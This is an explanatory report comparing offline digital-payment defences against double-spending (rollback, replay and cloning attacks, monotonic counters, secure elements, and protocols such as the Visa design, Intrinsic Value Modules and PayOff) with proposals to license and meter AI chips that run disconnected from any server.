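# Offline payment counters as a model for limiting the use of disconnected AI chips

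## What do offline payments and disconnected AI chips have in common?

An offline payment system lets two people exchange digital money when neither of their devices can reach a bank. The payer's card or phone stores the balance and subtracts each payment itself. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would use a similar method on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Under one of them, Offline Licensing, an AI chip would stop or slow down unless it held an unused chip license, a signed digital message that allows that particular chip a stated amount of use. Without a server monitoring it, a circuit or piece of firmware on the chip, called the meter, would measure the work done and subtract it from the amount of use left, called the allowance.

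An offline wallet and a disconnected AI chip both have to keep an accurate record, even though their owner would gain from a false one. The owner benefits if the wallet's balance doesn't fall after a payment, or if the chip's allowance doesn't fall after a day of computing. The owner also has physical possession of the device, plenty of time to tamper with it, and any tools they can buy, while nobody outside can check the record.

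Computer security usually aims to protect the owner, but here the owner is a possible attacker. Guiraud, Tundis and Winstel (2026), in *Perspectives on Objectives and Design Principles in Offline Payments*, distinguish two threats to digital money issued by a central bank. They call theft by an outsider a threat "of the first kind" and cheating by the rightful holder a threat "of the second kind". In their analysis, going offline makes no difference to outside theft but a great deal of difference to cheating by the holder. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, write that a major aim of chip security has been to protect users' secrets, whereas limiting the use of AI chips makes the users themselves possible attackers.

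### A wallet with 50 euros in it

Suppose a phone wallet stores its balance of 50 euros in an ordinary file. The file is encrypted, so the owner cannot read it, and signed, so the wallet program can detect any edit. The owner copies the file to a memory stick, then pays a bookseller 50 euros, which reduces the balance in the phone's file to zero. The owner then replaces that file with the old copy. The program decrypts it, confirms that the signature is valid and shows 50 euros, which the owner spends again at a bakery.

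The owner didn't need to break any encryption or forge anything, because the wallet really did write the restored file. The signature proves that, but it can't prove that the wallet hasn't written a newer file since. The baker can't tell that the money was already spent either, because the second payment carries a valid signature from a genuine wallet, and the only evidence against it is in the bookseller's device across town.

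This is double-spending, which means using the same digital value for two payments. Lars Hupel of Giesecke+Devrient, a security technology company, lists the same steps in an article that Ciobanu (2024) posted on the trade news site The Paypers. Hupel adds that payees cannot detect the fraud until they have a connection. Once both shops go online, the bank can usually see that 100 euros came out of a 50-euro wallet, but by then the shops have already handed over the book and the bread. Guiraud and colleagues call this a race attack, as opposed to a "strong" double-spend, which would stay hidden even after everyone reconnects.

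AI chips have the same problem. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, considers an owner who tries to use one chip license many times. The simplest defence is for the chip to record which licenses it has already used. But if the owner can write to the memory that holds this record, signing the record stops only crude edits, because the owner can still reload a version from before the license was used.

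### Forgery, replay, rollback and cloning

Four kinds of cheating come up again and again in both fields, and a signature check catches only one of them.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Does a signature check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Makes up a message or record that no authorised party wrote | Yes |
| Replay | Presents a genuine old message again so that it takes effect twice | No |
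| Rollback | Restores a device's genuine old stored state, which erases what the device has since spent or used | No |
| Cloning | Runs two copies of one protected state side by side | No |

The bookseller and the baker were victims of a rollback. In a replay, someone would have sent the bookseller's device the same payment message twice, and the device would have credited it both times. In cloning, the owner would have had two working wallets, each holding the same 50 euros, and could have spent from both at the same moment.

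These terms are not used consistently. Petrie uses "replay" for reloading an old record, which is rollback in the table's terms. Guiraud and colleagues treat rollback as a kind of cloning and say that offline it is in principle identical to replay. The two do seem identical in what the cheated shopkeeper loses, but the defences against them differ, so this report keeps the terms separate.

*Intrinsic Value Modules* (Fathi and Rahimi, 2026) describes a protected module that holds digital money and can transfer it to another such module without involving a bank. The protocol itself prevents replay, because each transfer has its own identifier and the receiving module accepts an identifier only once. But Fathi and Rahimi assume that the hardware prevents cloning and rollback. They write that their guarantees collapse without this protection, and they don't claim that existing hardware provides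 it. Better messages would not be enough, because the module has to store the list of identifiers it has accepted, and if an owner can roll that list back, old messages work again.

### The tools

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The signer uses a private key to compute a short value from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A chip can therefore store a regulator's public key without keeping it secret, and its owner still cannot write a license that the chip will accept. Signed state is stored data with a signature or an authentication code attached. An authentication code does a similar job with one shared secret key. Both prove who wrote the data, but not that the data is the latest version.

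A nonce is a number used once to tie a reply to one request. The device sends a new nonce with each request and accepts a reply only if its signature covers that nonce, so an old reply can't be reused. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes circuits that draw a random 128-bit nonce for each license request. Petrie estimates that even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance of a new nonce matching an old one would be about 1 in 10^25. But a nonce from the payee would not have protected the baker, because the restored wallet can sign the baker's new number just as it signed the bookseller's.

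A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that runs code and holds data shielded from the rest of the machine and from its owner. Cloud companies use TEEs to run customers' software without being able to see the customers' data. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the physical security of today's TEEs does not address an untrusted operator with unsupervised access to the hardware. A chip under license would be held by such an operator.

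A secure element is a separate tamper-resistant chip that holds keys and runs small programs. Bank cards, passports, SIM cards and most modern phones contain one. Hupel describes protections such as shielding, coatings and circuits that detect attempts to break in.

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its identity and the software it runs. A payee's device can use it to distinguish an approved wallet from an imitation running on a laptop. A regulator could use it to check that a chip runs the firmware that enforces licenses, rather than an earlier version that doesn't.

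The most direct defense against rollback is a monotonic counter, a stored number that the hardware allows to increase but never decrease, even after a loss of power. (Designers can build a slow one from eFuses or antifuses, which are bits on a chip that can change only once.) Suppose the 50-euro wallet has such a counter and writes the counter's value into the signed file each time it saves a balance. Before the visit to the bookshop, the file contains "50 euros, number 7" and the counter is at 7. After the payment, the file contains "0 euros, number 8" and the counter is at 8. The owner can still copy the old file back, but the program rejects it because its number, 7, no longer matches the counter.

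That example depends on two conditions. First, the program that compares the numbers must run somewhere the owner cannot alter it, such as a TEE or a secure element. Otherwise, the owner could delete the comparison. Second, the wallet's private key must be unable to leave the device. If the owner could copy the key and the counter along with everything else, each copy would count correctly on its own, and the counter would not prevent cloning. Similarly, O'Gara and colleagues note that in schemes that check a chip's location, an owner who can copy the chip's private key to a second chip can have the second chip answer in place of the first.

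### Why anyone would limit an AI chip after selling it

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The usual examples are Google's TPUs and data-centre graphics processors such as NVIDIA's H100. The largest training runs use many at once, more than 100,000 H100s for a frontier system according to O'Gara and colleagues. Yet high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule about them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

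*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sums up the case for regulating AI through its hardware with three properties of computing power. Computing power is detectable because training needs large sites and a lot of electricity, excludable because a seller can withhold chips, and quantifiable because one can count operations. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide.

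The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. An exporter may need an export license, which is legal permission to ship the goods and is unrelated to the digital chip license. Ansari points out that the export rules themselves provide no way to verify who uses a chip once it has left the seller, or to detect whether it was rerouted through a third country. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that smuggling was already happening and argues that controls built into the chips could replace some of the broad export bans that hurt American firms.

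With a chip license, a stolen or smuggled chip would run only until its allowance ran out. Some authors want to use the mechanism for more than export rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes Offline Licensing as a way for a regulator or treaty body to halt large-scale AI development by declining to renew licenses, even for chips already in place. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, three of which include firmware-based Offline Licensing.

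None of this is ready to deploy. CNAS found that many of the necessary security features already exist in commercial chips, but that they are not hardened against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Ansari lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research and development, meaning that they have plausible designs but no working prototypes.

### What "disconnected" covers

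A disconnected chip is one that no outside server can observe or command while it runs. That describes at least three rather different situations.

Some operators air-gap their chips, cutting them off from outside networks for security, often to stop intruders from stealing AI models. Such an operator may be entirely willing to follow the rules. The regulator can't supervise these chips live, but it can still exchange occasional messages with the operator. Petrie suggests that the operator could collect the chips' identification numbers and email them to the regulator, and that the licenses could come back by any route. Physical media would work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) mentions data diodes, links that carry data in one direction only, so that licenses could enter a closed facility without anything leaving it by the same path.

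A smuggled or stolen chip is a harder case, since the regulator does not know where it is and its holder would have to lie to obtain a license. It is unclear how many such chips there are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million, approximately, belong to smaller known companies and unknown holders, and Koopmanschap and Barten infer that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. That range is better read as an upper bound on the number of smuggled or stolen chips than as a count of them, because a lawful buyer may never have published anything about its chips.

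Finally, a known owner can deliberately keep chips offline to escape control. Petrie (2025) observes that an "off" signal cannot reliably reach chips that are disconnected, physically shielded and in unknown places. Offline Licensing avoids this problem by requiring the chip to receive regular permission to keep working, so the regulator can stop it by not renewing that permission.

Offline payments are the closest parallel to air-gapped chips. But Guiraud and colleagues assume that every user will go online from time to time, when the bank can check for double-spending. The holder of a smuggled chip lacks a payment user's reasons to go online.

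### Two separate literatures

No published work appears to have compared offline payments with chip licensing. In the payments literature, Fathi and Rahimi come closest. They note that the core of their protocol guarantees only that any authorised change takes effect at most once, so it could govern things other than a balance. They have in mind other kinds of asset and programmable spending conditions, and do not mention AI chips.

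Writers on AI chips have looked for precedents outside offline payments. CNAS likens operating licenses for chips to the product keys that unlock commercial software. O'Gara and colleagues cite Secure Boot, which checks a computer's firmware for a valid signature before the machine starts, and Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a license to unlock certain processor functions. Ansari draws on finance, but for the rule that banks must know their customers. Ansari's explanation for the gap is that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists write most of the work on governing AI hardware and seldom discuss the engineering, while hardware-security engineers rarely discuss governance.

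Any comparison therefore has to rely on published designs for each, and those designs are for different machines. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on tamper resistance concerns smart cards and other low-power chips. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts and combines several pieces of silicon in one package. A protective enclosure for it would have to release all that heat while still preventing the owner from reaching the chip.

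## How does a payment device stop the same money being spent twice?

A single counter was enough to stop the owner of the 50-euro wallet from restoring an old file. A working payment system also has to load money onto the device, pass it to a stranger, and let the stranger bank it or spend it again. Each of those steps produces a signed message that somebody might try to use twice. *Towards a Two-Tier Hierarchical Infrastructure* (Christodorescu, Gu and colleagues, 2020) sets out a protocol for these steps and lists the checks each device makes. Researchers at the payments company Visa designed it for central bank digital currency, which is money a central bank issues in digital form.

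A wallet provider, such as a bank, runs a server that holds the users' online accounts. The payer's phone has a TEE, in which a small trusted program keeps the offline balance. The payee needs only an ordinary app, unless they also want to spend money offline. Christodorescu and colleagues assume that any user may cheat, alone or in a group, and may alter or block messages between the server and the trusted program. But they assume that nobody can break into the TEE or roll back the data that the program stores.

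### Registering a wallet

The owner first opens an account. The phone's ordinary app creates a pair of keys and sends the public one to the server. The server records it, sets the online balance to zero and sends back a certificate, which is the server's signature on that public key. This is all a user needs to receive money.

To spend money offline, the owner must also register the trusted program. The program creates a pair of keys inside the TEE, and the private key stays there. The TEE's operating system signs the program's public key with another key, which the phone's manufacturer built into the hardware. The server has this signature, called the attestation, verified against the manufacturer's information. It then issues a certificate for the program's key, with a label showing that the key belongs to a trusted program. The server also records which account the program belongs to,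 and registers only one program per account. Until the program has its certificate, it will not load, pay or receive money.

This procedure matters because a shopkeeper never sees the customer's balance. The shopkeeper's device receives only a signed payment and a certificate showing that the wallet provider checked the key and found that it came from a genuine TEE running the approved program. That program signs a payment only after subtracting the money, so the signature is good evidence that the customer had the money, provided that the owner hasn't altered the program, its stored data or its key.

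### What the trusted program stores and checks

Besides its keys and certificate, the program stores four things:

- the offline balance
- a counter, *i*, of deposits and withdrawals
- a counter, *j*, of payments made
- a log of payments received from other people

In this protocol, a "deposit" moves money from the online account onto the phone, and a "withdrawal" moves it back. Some other designs swap these terms. The table lists the checks for each operation. The trusted program performs all of them except those for a claim, which the server performs.

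| Operation | What must be true | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The message's index is exactly *i* + 1, and the server's signature covers this program's key, this amount and this index | Balance rises, *i* rises by 1 |
| Pay | The balance covers the amount | Balance falls, *j* rises by 1, and the program signs the payment |
| Collect | The payer's certificate and signature are valid, the payment names this program as payee, and the log doesn't already contain it | Balance rises, and the payment enters the log |
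| Withdraw | The balance covers the amount | Balance falls, *i* rises by 1, and the program signs the amount and the new *i* |
| Claim | The payer's certificate and signature are valid, the payee uses an ordinary app, and the server's log doesn't already contain the payment | The payee's online balance rises, and the payment enters the server's log |

When the owner asks for a deposit, the server checks the online balance, subtracts the amount and adds 1 to its own copy of *i*. It then signs the deposit message. The signature covers the program's key, so the owner can't load the same deposit onto two phones, and the amount, so the owner can't turn 50 euros into 500. The index *i* prevents the owner from loading the deposit twice on the same phone.

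A withdrawal works in reverse. The program subtracts the money and signs a message with the next index, and the server pays out only if that index is exactly one above its own copy. The two copies of *i* therefore match as long as every message arrives. If the owner's phone loses a deposit message, the server's copy is one ahead, and the program rejects every later deposit until it receives the missing one. The published procedure has no step for resending it.

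### Paying, collecting and claiming

For an offline payment, the payee's device sends the payer's phone the amount and the payee's certificate. The trusted program checks its balance, subtracts the amount, adds 1 to *j* and signs a payment that contains the amount, both certificates and the new *j*. The payee's device checks the certificate and signature, confirms that the payment is addressed to the payee, and looks for it in a log of earlier payments. If the payment isn't there, the device accepts and logs it.

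The purpose of *j* is to make every payment different. Without it, a customer who bought two 20-euro books from the same shop would produce two identical payments, and the shop's device would reject the second as a copy of the first. The payee's device can't check whether *j* is the next number in sequence, because it has no record of the wallet's payments to other people.

A payee who has a trusted program collects the payment into it and can then spend the money while still offline. Guiraud and colleagues call this property transferability. A payee with only an ordinary app must wait for a connection and claim the money from the server. The server prevents a payee from doing both with one payment by rejecting claims on payments made to trusted programs, which it identifies by a label in the payee's certificate. Otherwise, a shopkeeper could collect 20 euros offline and then claim the same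 20 euros online.

Where each log is stored depends on who would gain by erasing it. A shopkeeper with an ordinary app uses the log to guard against customers who replay old payments, and has no reason to erase it. But a shopkeeper who collects payments into a trusted program could gain by erasing its log and collecting the same payment again, so that log has to be in protected storage. The program as written never deletes an entry, so a busy shop would eventually fill this storage, which Christodorescu and colleagues say is usually 4 megabytes on a phone.

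### Three attempts to cheat

Suppose the owner of a new wallet deposits 50 euros and then pays a bookseller 20 euros. The bookseller uses an ordinary app.

| Moment | Balance | *i* | *j* |
|---|---|---|---|
| After registration | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the deposit | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| After the payment | 30 | 1 | 1 |

The owner might try to replay a deposit by saving the server's deposit message and giving it to the program again. The message has index 1, but the program's *i* is already 1, so it will accept only a deposit with index 2. If the owner changes the index to 2, the signature no longer matches. Loading the message into a friend's wallet doesn't work either, because the signature covers the first wallet's key.

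**Replaying the payment.** The owner sends the bookseller the same 20-euro payment again, hoping to get a second book. The bookseller's device finds the payment in its log and rejects it. A baker's device would also reject it, because the payment names the bookseller as the payee. The bookseller can't claim the payment twice either, because the server keeps its own log.

**Restoring the old balance.** Before going to the bookshop, the owner copies the program's stored data, when the balance is 50 euros, *i* is 1 and *j* is 0. After paying 20 euros for the book, the owner puts the copy back. If the phone allows this, which Christodorescu and colleagues assume it does not, the program again has a balance of 50 euros and signs a 50-euro payment to the baker. The baker's device accepts the payment because it finds a valid certificate, a valid signature, the right payee and no earlier copy of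 the payment. The owner has now spent 70 euros from a 50-euro deposit.

The message counters don't prevent this. Payments don't affect *i*, so the restored value of 1 still matches the server's copy, and the owner can keep making deposits. Restoring the old balance also reset the payment counter *j* to 0, so the payments to the baker and the bookseller are both numbered 1. The repeated number is evidence of fraud, but the baker has seen only one of the payments. The server would also miss it if it followed the published procedure exactly, because it checks its log for an identical payment, and these two have different amounts and payees.

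The third attempt fails if the assumption about storage holds. Christodorescu and colleagues rely on a protected area of the phone's memory, where a hardware counter rises with every write, so old data can be detected.

A message counter can expose a rollback if somebody else holds a copy of it that the owner can't change. Suppose the owner moves all 50 euros back to the online account instead of visiting the bookshop. That withdrawal has index 2, and the server's copy of *i* rises to 2. The owner then restores the old data and tries to withdraw the 50 euros again. The program signs another withdrawal with index 2, but the server accepts only index 3, so it rejects the request. The owner could still spend the restored 50 euros offline at the bakery, because the baker has no copy of *i* to compare.

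Protection against replay also depends on the storage, because the counters in the messages stop replay only while the stored counters are safe from rollback. If the owner could restore the wallet to its state just after registration, when *i* was 0, the program would accept the old deposit message again.

### Intrinsic Value Modules

The Visa program subtracts the money before it signs a payment, but it doesn't keep a copy. If the phone crashes and loses the signed message before the bookseller receives it, the customer loses the 20 euros. In Fathi and Rahimi's Intrinsic Value Module protocol, the payer's module keeps a record of each unfinished transfer to handle interruptions.

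Fathi and Rahimi's design also does without the server's accounts. In the Visa design, the offline balance is money that the user has moved out of an online account, whereas here the balance inside the module is the money itself. An authorised issuer puts money into modules, which can then transfer it to each other. Both the payer and the payee must have a module.

A 20-euro payment to the bookseller has four steps:

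1. **Request.** The bookseller's module creates a new identifier for the transfer and stores it. It sends the identifier and the amount to the payer's module, together with an attestation that it is a genuine module.
2. **Debit.** The payer's module checks the request and its own balance. It subtracts 20 euros and records the transfer as pending, in a single step that either happens completely or not at all. It then signs a transfer certificate, which is the payment message, naming the bookseller's module, the amount and the identifier.
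3. **Credit.** The bookseller's module checks that the certificate matches the request it stored. In a single step, it marks the identifier as used and adds 20 euros to its balance. It then sends back a signed receipt.
4. **Completion.** The payer's module checks the receipt and deletes its pending record.

In the second step, the payer's module must save the debit in permanent storage before it releases the certificate, because the payer controls the module's power supply. If the module released the certificate first, the payer could send it to the bookseller and cut the power before the module subtracted anything. The bookseller would receive 20 euros, and the payer's module would restart with all 50. If the module saves the debit first, cutting the power leaves the payer with 30 euros and a pending record, which the module can use to send the certificate again. The bookseller's module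 likewise saves the credit before it sends the receipt.

Resending any of these messages does no harm. If the payer's module receives the same request twice, it returns the pending transfer without subtracting another 20 euros. If the bookseller's module receives the same certificate twice, it detects that the identifier has been used and can resend a lost receipt without crediting the money again.

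But a failure can still lock money up. Suppose the bookseller's module is destroyed just after the payer's module subtracts the 20 euros. The payer can't spend that money, and the bookseller will never receive it. The payer's module can't safely take the money back after, say, a week without a receipt, because a missing receipt could mean that the bookseller's module is broken, is out of reach, or has already credited the money and lost the receipt. If the payer's module took back the 20 euros while the certificate was still usable, the payer would have 50 euros and the bookseller could have 20. Fathi and Rahimi therefore provide no refund in the basic protocol. A safe refund would require either proof that the bookseller's module hadn't accepted the certificate and never could, or the addition of an outside authority or timeout rule to the protocol.

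Their argument that nobody can create money this way is short. Let S be the total that the issuer has put into the system, and let B₁, B₂ and so on be the balances that the modules can spend. The protocol keeps

B₁ + B₂ + … ≤ S.

Suppose that S is 50 euros, all of it in the payer's module, and the payer sends 20 euros. After the debit, the balances are 30 and 0, so the total is temporarily 20 euros short. After the credit, they are 30 and 20, and the total is 50 again. Every certificate is created after a debit of the same amount, and only one module can credit it, and only once. A credit can therefore never exceed the earlier debit, and a lost message leaves the total too low.

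The guarantee covers only the two devices in a transfer. Modules that haven't connected to each other share no payment history, and an offline module can't receive notice that the issuer has since cancelled another module's approval. The inequality also depends on hardware protections that Fathi and Rahimi assume, without claiming that current devices provide them. They describe their module as a specification of what hardware would have to do. Their account of the protocol's logic is persuasive, but they give no evidence that anyone can build the module.

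### Putting the money on a smart card

Two groups have tested designs that keep the money in a secure element instead of a phone's TEE. Secure hardware already protects card details and login keys. But *Digital Euro* (2026), a critique of the European Central Bank's plans for offline payments, points out that in those uses the owner has nothing to gain by breaking in.

Androulaki, De Caro and colleagues at IBM Research in Zurich considered using a TEE in *Secure and Privacy-preserving CBDC Offline Payments using a Secure Element*. They decided against it because TEEs run many different programs, which gives attackers more ways in, and because attackers had already broken them many times. The secure elements built into phones seemed strong enough, but outside developers couldn't program them to run the protocol, so the group used a separate smart card that exchanges data with the phone at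 close range.

Their card holds tokens instead of a balance. Each token is a digital banknote with a fixed value that the payer can't split, so someone with a single 50-euro token couldn't use it to buy a 20-euro book. The card only generates a random one-off code for each token it receives, signs the token over to the next owner, and deletes it once the payment has gone through. The phone does the heavier computing, including the proofs that keep users anonymous.

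To prevent double-spending, the card signs each token over to only one recipient code. It will repeat that signature as often as the phone requests it, so the payer can retry a payment to the bookseller if the connection between card and phone fails. The payer can't then send the same token to the baker, because that would require a signature for a different code. In Fathi and Rahimi's protocol, the identifier in the pending record serves the same purpose.

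In tests, the card took less than 400 milliseconds to authorise a payment. Each token carries a record of every earlier transfer, and the payee's phone must check them all, which took less than a second even with 32 transfers. If somebody breaks a card, an auditor can use the same record to identify a double-spender. Androulaki and colleagues compare the secure element to the hologram on a banknote, which makes successful counterfeiting rare but not impossible.

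In *Balancing Compliance and Privacy in Offline CBDC Transactions*, Michalopoulos, Mack and colleagues (2025) store money as an ordinary balance, so users can pay any amount. They ran the protocol on commercial smart cards, which hold the balance, a transaction log and spending limits. The phone supplies power, provides a screen and passes messages along. It doesn't need to be trusted, because a card accepts a payment only from another genuine card.

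The bookseller's card first creates and stores a random transaction number. Both cards record the payment as pending, check each other's certificates and set up an encrypted connection. The customer's card then subtracts the 20 euros and marks the payment as completed in one indivisible step, and the bookseller's card adds the money in another indivisible step. The bookseller's card accepts a payment message only if it contains the number it has just created, so it rejects messages from earlier sales. Because the card compares a new payment with only one number, it doesn't need the ever-growing log of the Visa design.

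If the connection fails after the customer's card has subtracted the money, the bookseller's card can request the payment again. The customer's card finds the completed payment in its log and resends the message without subtracting another 20 euros. As described, though, both cards check only the latest entry in their logs. If the customer buys bread before returning to the bookshop, the interrupted payment is no longer the latest entry, and the cards can't recover it. Fathi and Rahimi's modules would keep the pending record until the receipt arrived, which would take more storage.

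A payment took about 4.8 seconds on average, including 3.5 seconds for the cards to check each other and set up the encrypted connection. The time didn't depend on how many payments the cards had made before. Michalopoulos and colleagues also tried a variant that took 3.9 seconds, but it gave past messages less protection if an attacker later obtained a card's permanent key.

In the Visa design, the trusted program's data usually sits in the phone's main storage, and the protocol needs a special protected area there to detect old copies. A smart card keeps its balance or tokens in its own memory, so an owner attempting a rollback would have no file to copy and would have to get into the chip itself. Neither group tested whether an owner could do that. Their measurements show that ordinary cards are fast enough to run the protocols, but the protection against double-spending rests on the assumption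 that the cards are very hard to break.

If that assumption fails, the payee can't make up for it. *On the Operational Resilience of CBDC* (2025) warns that someone who broke a single secure element could send counterfeit money to an accomplice's device. Without further safeguards, people who received such money offline couldn't tell it from real money, and the central bank would bear the loss.

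## What do payment systems do when a device is broken?

All of these protocols fail if an owner gains control of the protected part of their own device. *Design Choices for Central Bank Digital Currency* (Allen, Čapkun and colleagues, 2020) describes two problems with relying on that part, which Christodorescu and colleagues repeated. Owners have a strong incentive to break their own devices because they can make money by doing so, and a single broken device is enough for unlimited double-spending.

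*PayOff* (Beer, Zingg and colleagues, 2024) calls it naive to assume that nobody will break a device's security. Researchers have demonstrated many attacks on secure elements and trusted execution environments (TEEs). The security guarantees of TEEs also often don't cover rollback attacks, in which an attacker restores a device to an earlier state, and that is enough to spend the same money twice. Requiring the paying and receiving devices to be close together probably wouldn't limit the fraud much, because an attacker can relay the messages over a long distance.

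Besides the owner, the manufacturer of the secure hardware could attack the system. Guiraud and colleagues warn that in most cases the manufacturer could double-spend on a devastating scale, because it is very hard to rule out a hidden way of cloning or rolling back a chip at the factory. A central bank that adds offline payments therefore also has to trust its hardware suppliers.

For these reasons, some designers add a second defence that identifies double-spenders afterwards and limits how much they can take in the meantime.

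### A sound wallet and a consistent ledger

Guiraud and colleagues work at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, but write in their own names. They argue that double-spending is a "structural risk" wherever people can receive money offline and then spend it offline. The central bank can check an online payment against a common ledger before the payee hands anything over. Nobody can do that in time for an offline payment, so the payer's wallet has to ensure that the money hasn't already been spent.

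Secure hardware can keep that wallet's program running as written and its balance correct, but it can't make the common ledger consistent, with everyone's records fitting together into one history. After the rollback that cheated the bookseller and the baker, each shop's records are consistent on their own, and the contradiction appears only when somebody compares the two.

Fathi and Rahimi make nearly the same distinction, but are more optimistic about what a sound wallet achieves. The two papers are compatible. If every wallet were sound, the lack of a common ledger wouldn't create extra money. The risk is structural because, when a wallet fails, nothing else in an offline payment would stop the fraud.

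### Electronic cash that names the cheat

The idea of catching double-spenders afterwards dates back to at least 1990, when secure elements were in their infancy. That year, David Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor published *Untraceable Electronic Cash*. They wanted the bank to learn nothing about how honest customers spent their money, but to learn the name of anyone who spent the same coin twice.

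In their scheme, each digital coin contains pairs of numbers. The numbers in a pair reveal the owner's identity when combined, but either one alone looks random. When the owner pays, the shop asks to see one number from each pair, chosen at random, and later sends these numbers to the bank with the coin. An honest customer has revealed only half of every pair, so the bank can't tell who they are.

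If the customer spends the coin again, the second shop makes its own random choices. If the two shops' choices differ for any pair, the bank receives both halves of that pair and can work out who the customer is. With 20 pairs, the chance that both shops make the same choices for every pair is about one in a million.

The bank signs each coin "blind", without seeing its contents, so that it can't recognise the coin later. To stop customers from hiding a false name inside, the bank makes them prepare more pairs than the coin needs, opens a random selection, and signs the rest only if none of the opened pairs contains a false name.

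This scheme doesn't prevent the second payment, and the payee has to deposit a coin before using the money again. Later researchers made electronic cash transferable, so a coin can pass between several people offline. Beer and colleagues note that the coin then grows in size with every payment.

### Serial numbers and tags in PayOff

PayOff keeps the secure element but adds a way to detect double-spending if somebody breaks it. It stores money as a balance, and a payee can spend the money they receive before reconnecting.

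Each wallet has a secret key, a balance and a counter of payments sent. The phone seals these into a commitment, which is a number that fixes the contents without revealing them. For each payment, it also computes a serial number from the secret key and the new counter value, and a double-spending tag:

tag = identity + commitment × *r*

Here *r* is a secret number that the phone also derives from the key and the counter. When the payee's phone reconnects, it sends the serial number, the commitment and the tag to the central bank.

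In an example with unrealistically small numbers, the owner's identity is 12, *r* is 5 and the commitment after paying the bookseller is 3, so the tag is 12 + 3 × 5 = 27. The central bank can't find the identity from that tag alone because it doesn't know *r*.

The owner now rolls the wallet back and pays the baker. The rollback returns the counter to its old value and the payment raises it to the same number as before, so the serial number and *r* are the same. The commitment is different, say 7, because the payee is different. The new tag is 12 + 7 × 5 = 47.

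Once both payments arrive, the central bank sees one serial number with two different commitments. The tags differ by 20 and the commitments by 4, so *r* must be 20 ÷ 4 = 5. The identity is 27 − 3 × 5 = 12. The real calculation works the same way with 254-bit numbers.

A cheat with a broken secure element might try to send a false serial number or tag, so the payer must supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows that the phone computed both values correctly, that the counter rose by one, and that the balance covered the payment and fell by the right amount. The payee's phone rejects the payment if the proof fails.

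The proofs also limit what an attacker gains by breaking a device. In the Visa design, anyone who extracted the trusted program's private key could sign payments for any amount. In PayOff, the attacker still has to start from a balance that traces back to one the central bank signed. They can spend that balance many times, but they can't forge a larger one.

### Who pays, and who has to explain

Detecting counterfeit money doesn't determine who should bear the loss. With banknotes and most electronic cash, the payee bears it. Under the European Commission's proposal for the digital euro, offline payments would settle on the devices themselves. Beer and colleagues take this to mean that honest payees keep even counterfeit money, at the central bank's expense. They see a reason to treat counterfeit digital euros differently from counterfeit cash, since a shopkeeper can at least inspect a banknote.

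Because an attacker could then double-spend to an accomplice, PayOff also requires someone who received the counterfeit money to come forward.

If the baker reconnects before the bookseller, the central bank has seen no conflict yet, so it treats the baker's 50 euros as legitimate. When the bookseller reconnects, the serial number is already on the ledger, so the central bank refuses to approve the payment in the usual way. Although the bookseller was paid first, they have to give their name, the amount, and the series of payments the money came through before they can keep it.

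If the bookseller has already passed 20 of those euros to a supplier, and the supplier reconnects first, the supplier has to explain instead of the bookseller. Once one person in the chain has explained, the others who depend on the same payment don't have to.

So an honest person can lose their privacy because a stranger broke a device. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Senn, Judmayer and colleagues, 2026), which compares 36 payment designs, lists this among PayOff's drawbacks. Beer and colleagues also acknowledge that a dishonest central bank could falsely report a double-spend to reveal someone's identity, and they suggest requiring the bank to prove the fraud first.

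The evidence also makes payments larger and slower, because a payee needs proof of the payer's recent history, which may include payments from other people who haven't reconnected. In a test on a laptop, every 50 additional unapproved entries added about 46 kilobytes to a payment message. Beer and colleagues estimate that someone who stayed offline for a week and received money every day would have about 55 such entries, and their last payment would take 1.3 seconds. A payment after six months without receiving anything would take nearly 5 seconds. A phone or smart card might be slower. Guiraud and colleagues warn that zero-knowledge proofs can take several seconds on the limited hardware of a secure element.

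### Limits and deadlines

A holding limit caps how much a wallet can hold. Its main purpose in the digital euro is to stop people from moving so much money out of commercial banks that the banks become unstable, but it also restricts fraud. In PayOff, the payee's wallet must prove that its new balance is within the limit.

A limit on a wallet's balance is hard to enforce, because a user can hold back an incoming payment message and deliver it to the wallet later. A user at the limit could collect undelivered payments and have more money available than the balance shows. PayOff ties each payment to the payee's exact wallet state at the time of the request, so any other payment the payee makes or receives first cancels it. However, an honest user can lose money as a result, because a payee who makes another payment before the message arrives can no longer collect the original amount.

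A holding limit does not cap the total loss from a broken device. Suppose the limit is 500 euros and the attacker spends the same 500 euros at 40 shops. The shops receive 20,000 euros, of which 19,500 never existed. The limit keeps each payment small, so the attacker has to find more payees, but it doesn't restrict how many they can pay. A per-user limit also depends on proper registration because, as Senn and colleagues point out, someone who can open wallets under several identities can get around it.

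PayOff limits how long a wallet can be used without synchronising with the central bank. Each wallet records when it last synchronised, and the payee's phone checks that it hasn't expired before accepting money. To synchronise, the owner has to prove that the central bank has approved the wallet's latest state. Anyone hiding a counterfeit payment therefore has to identify themselves, give up the money, stop using the wallet, or return it to an earlier state and risk becoming a double-spender too.

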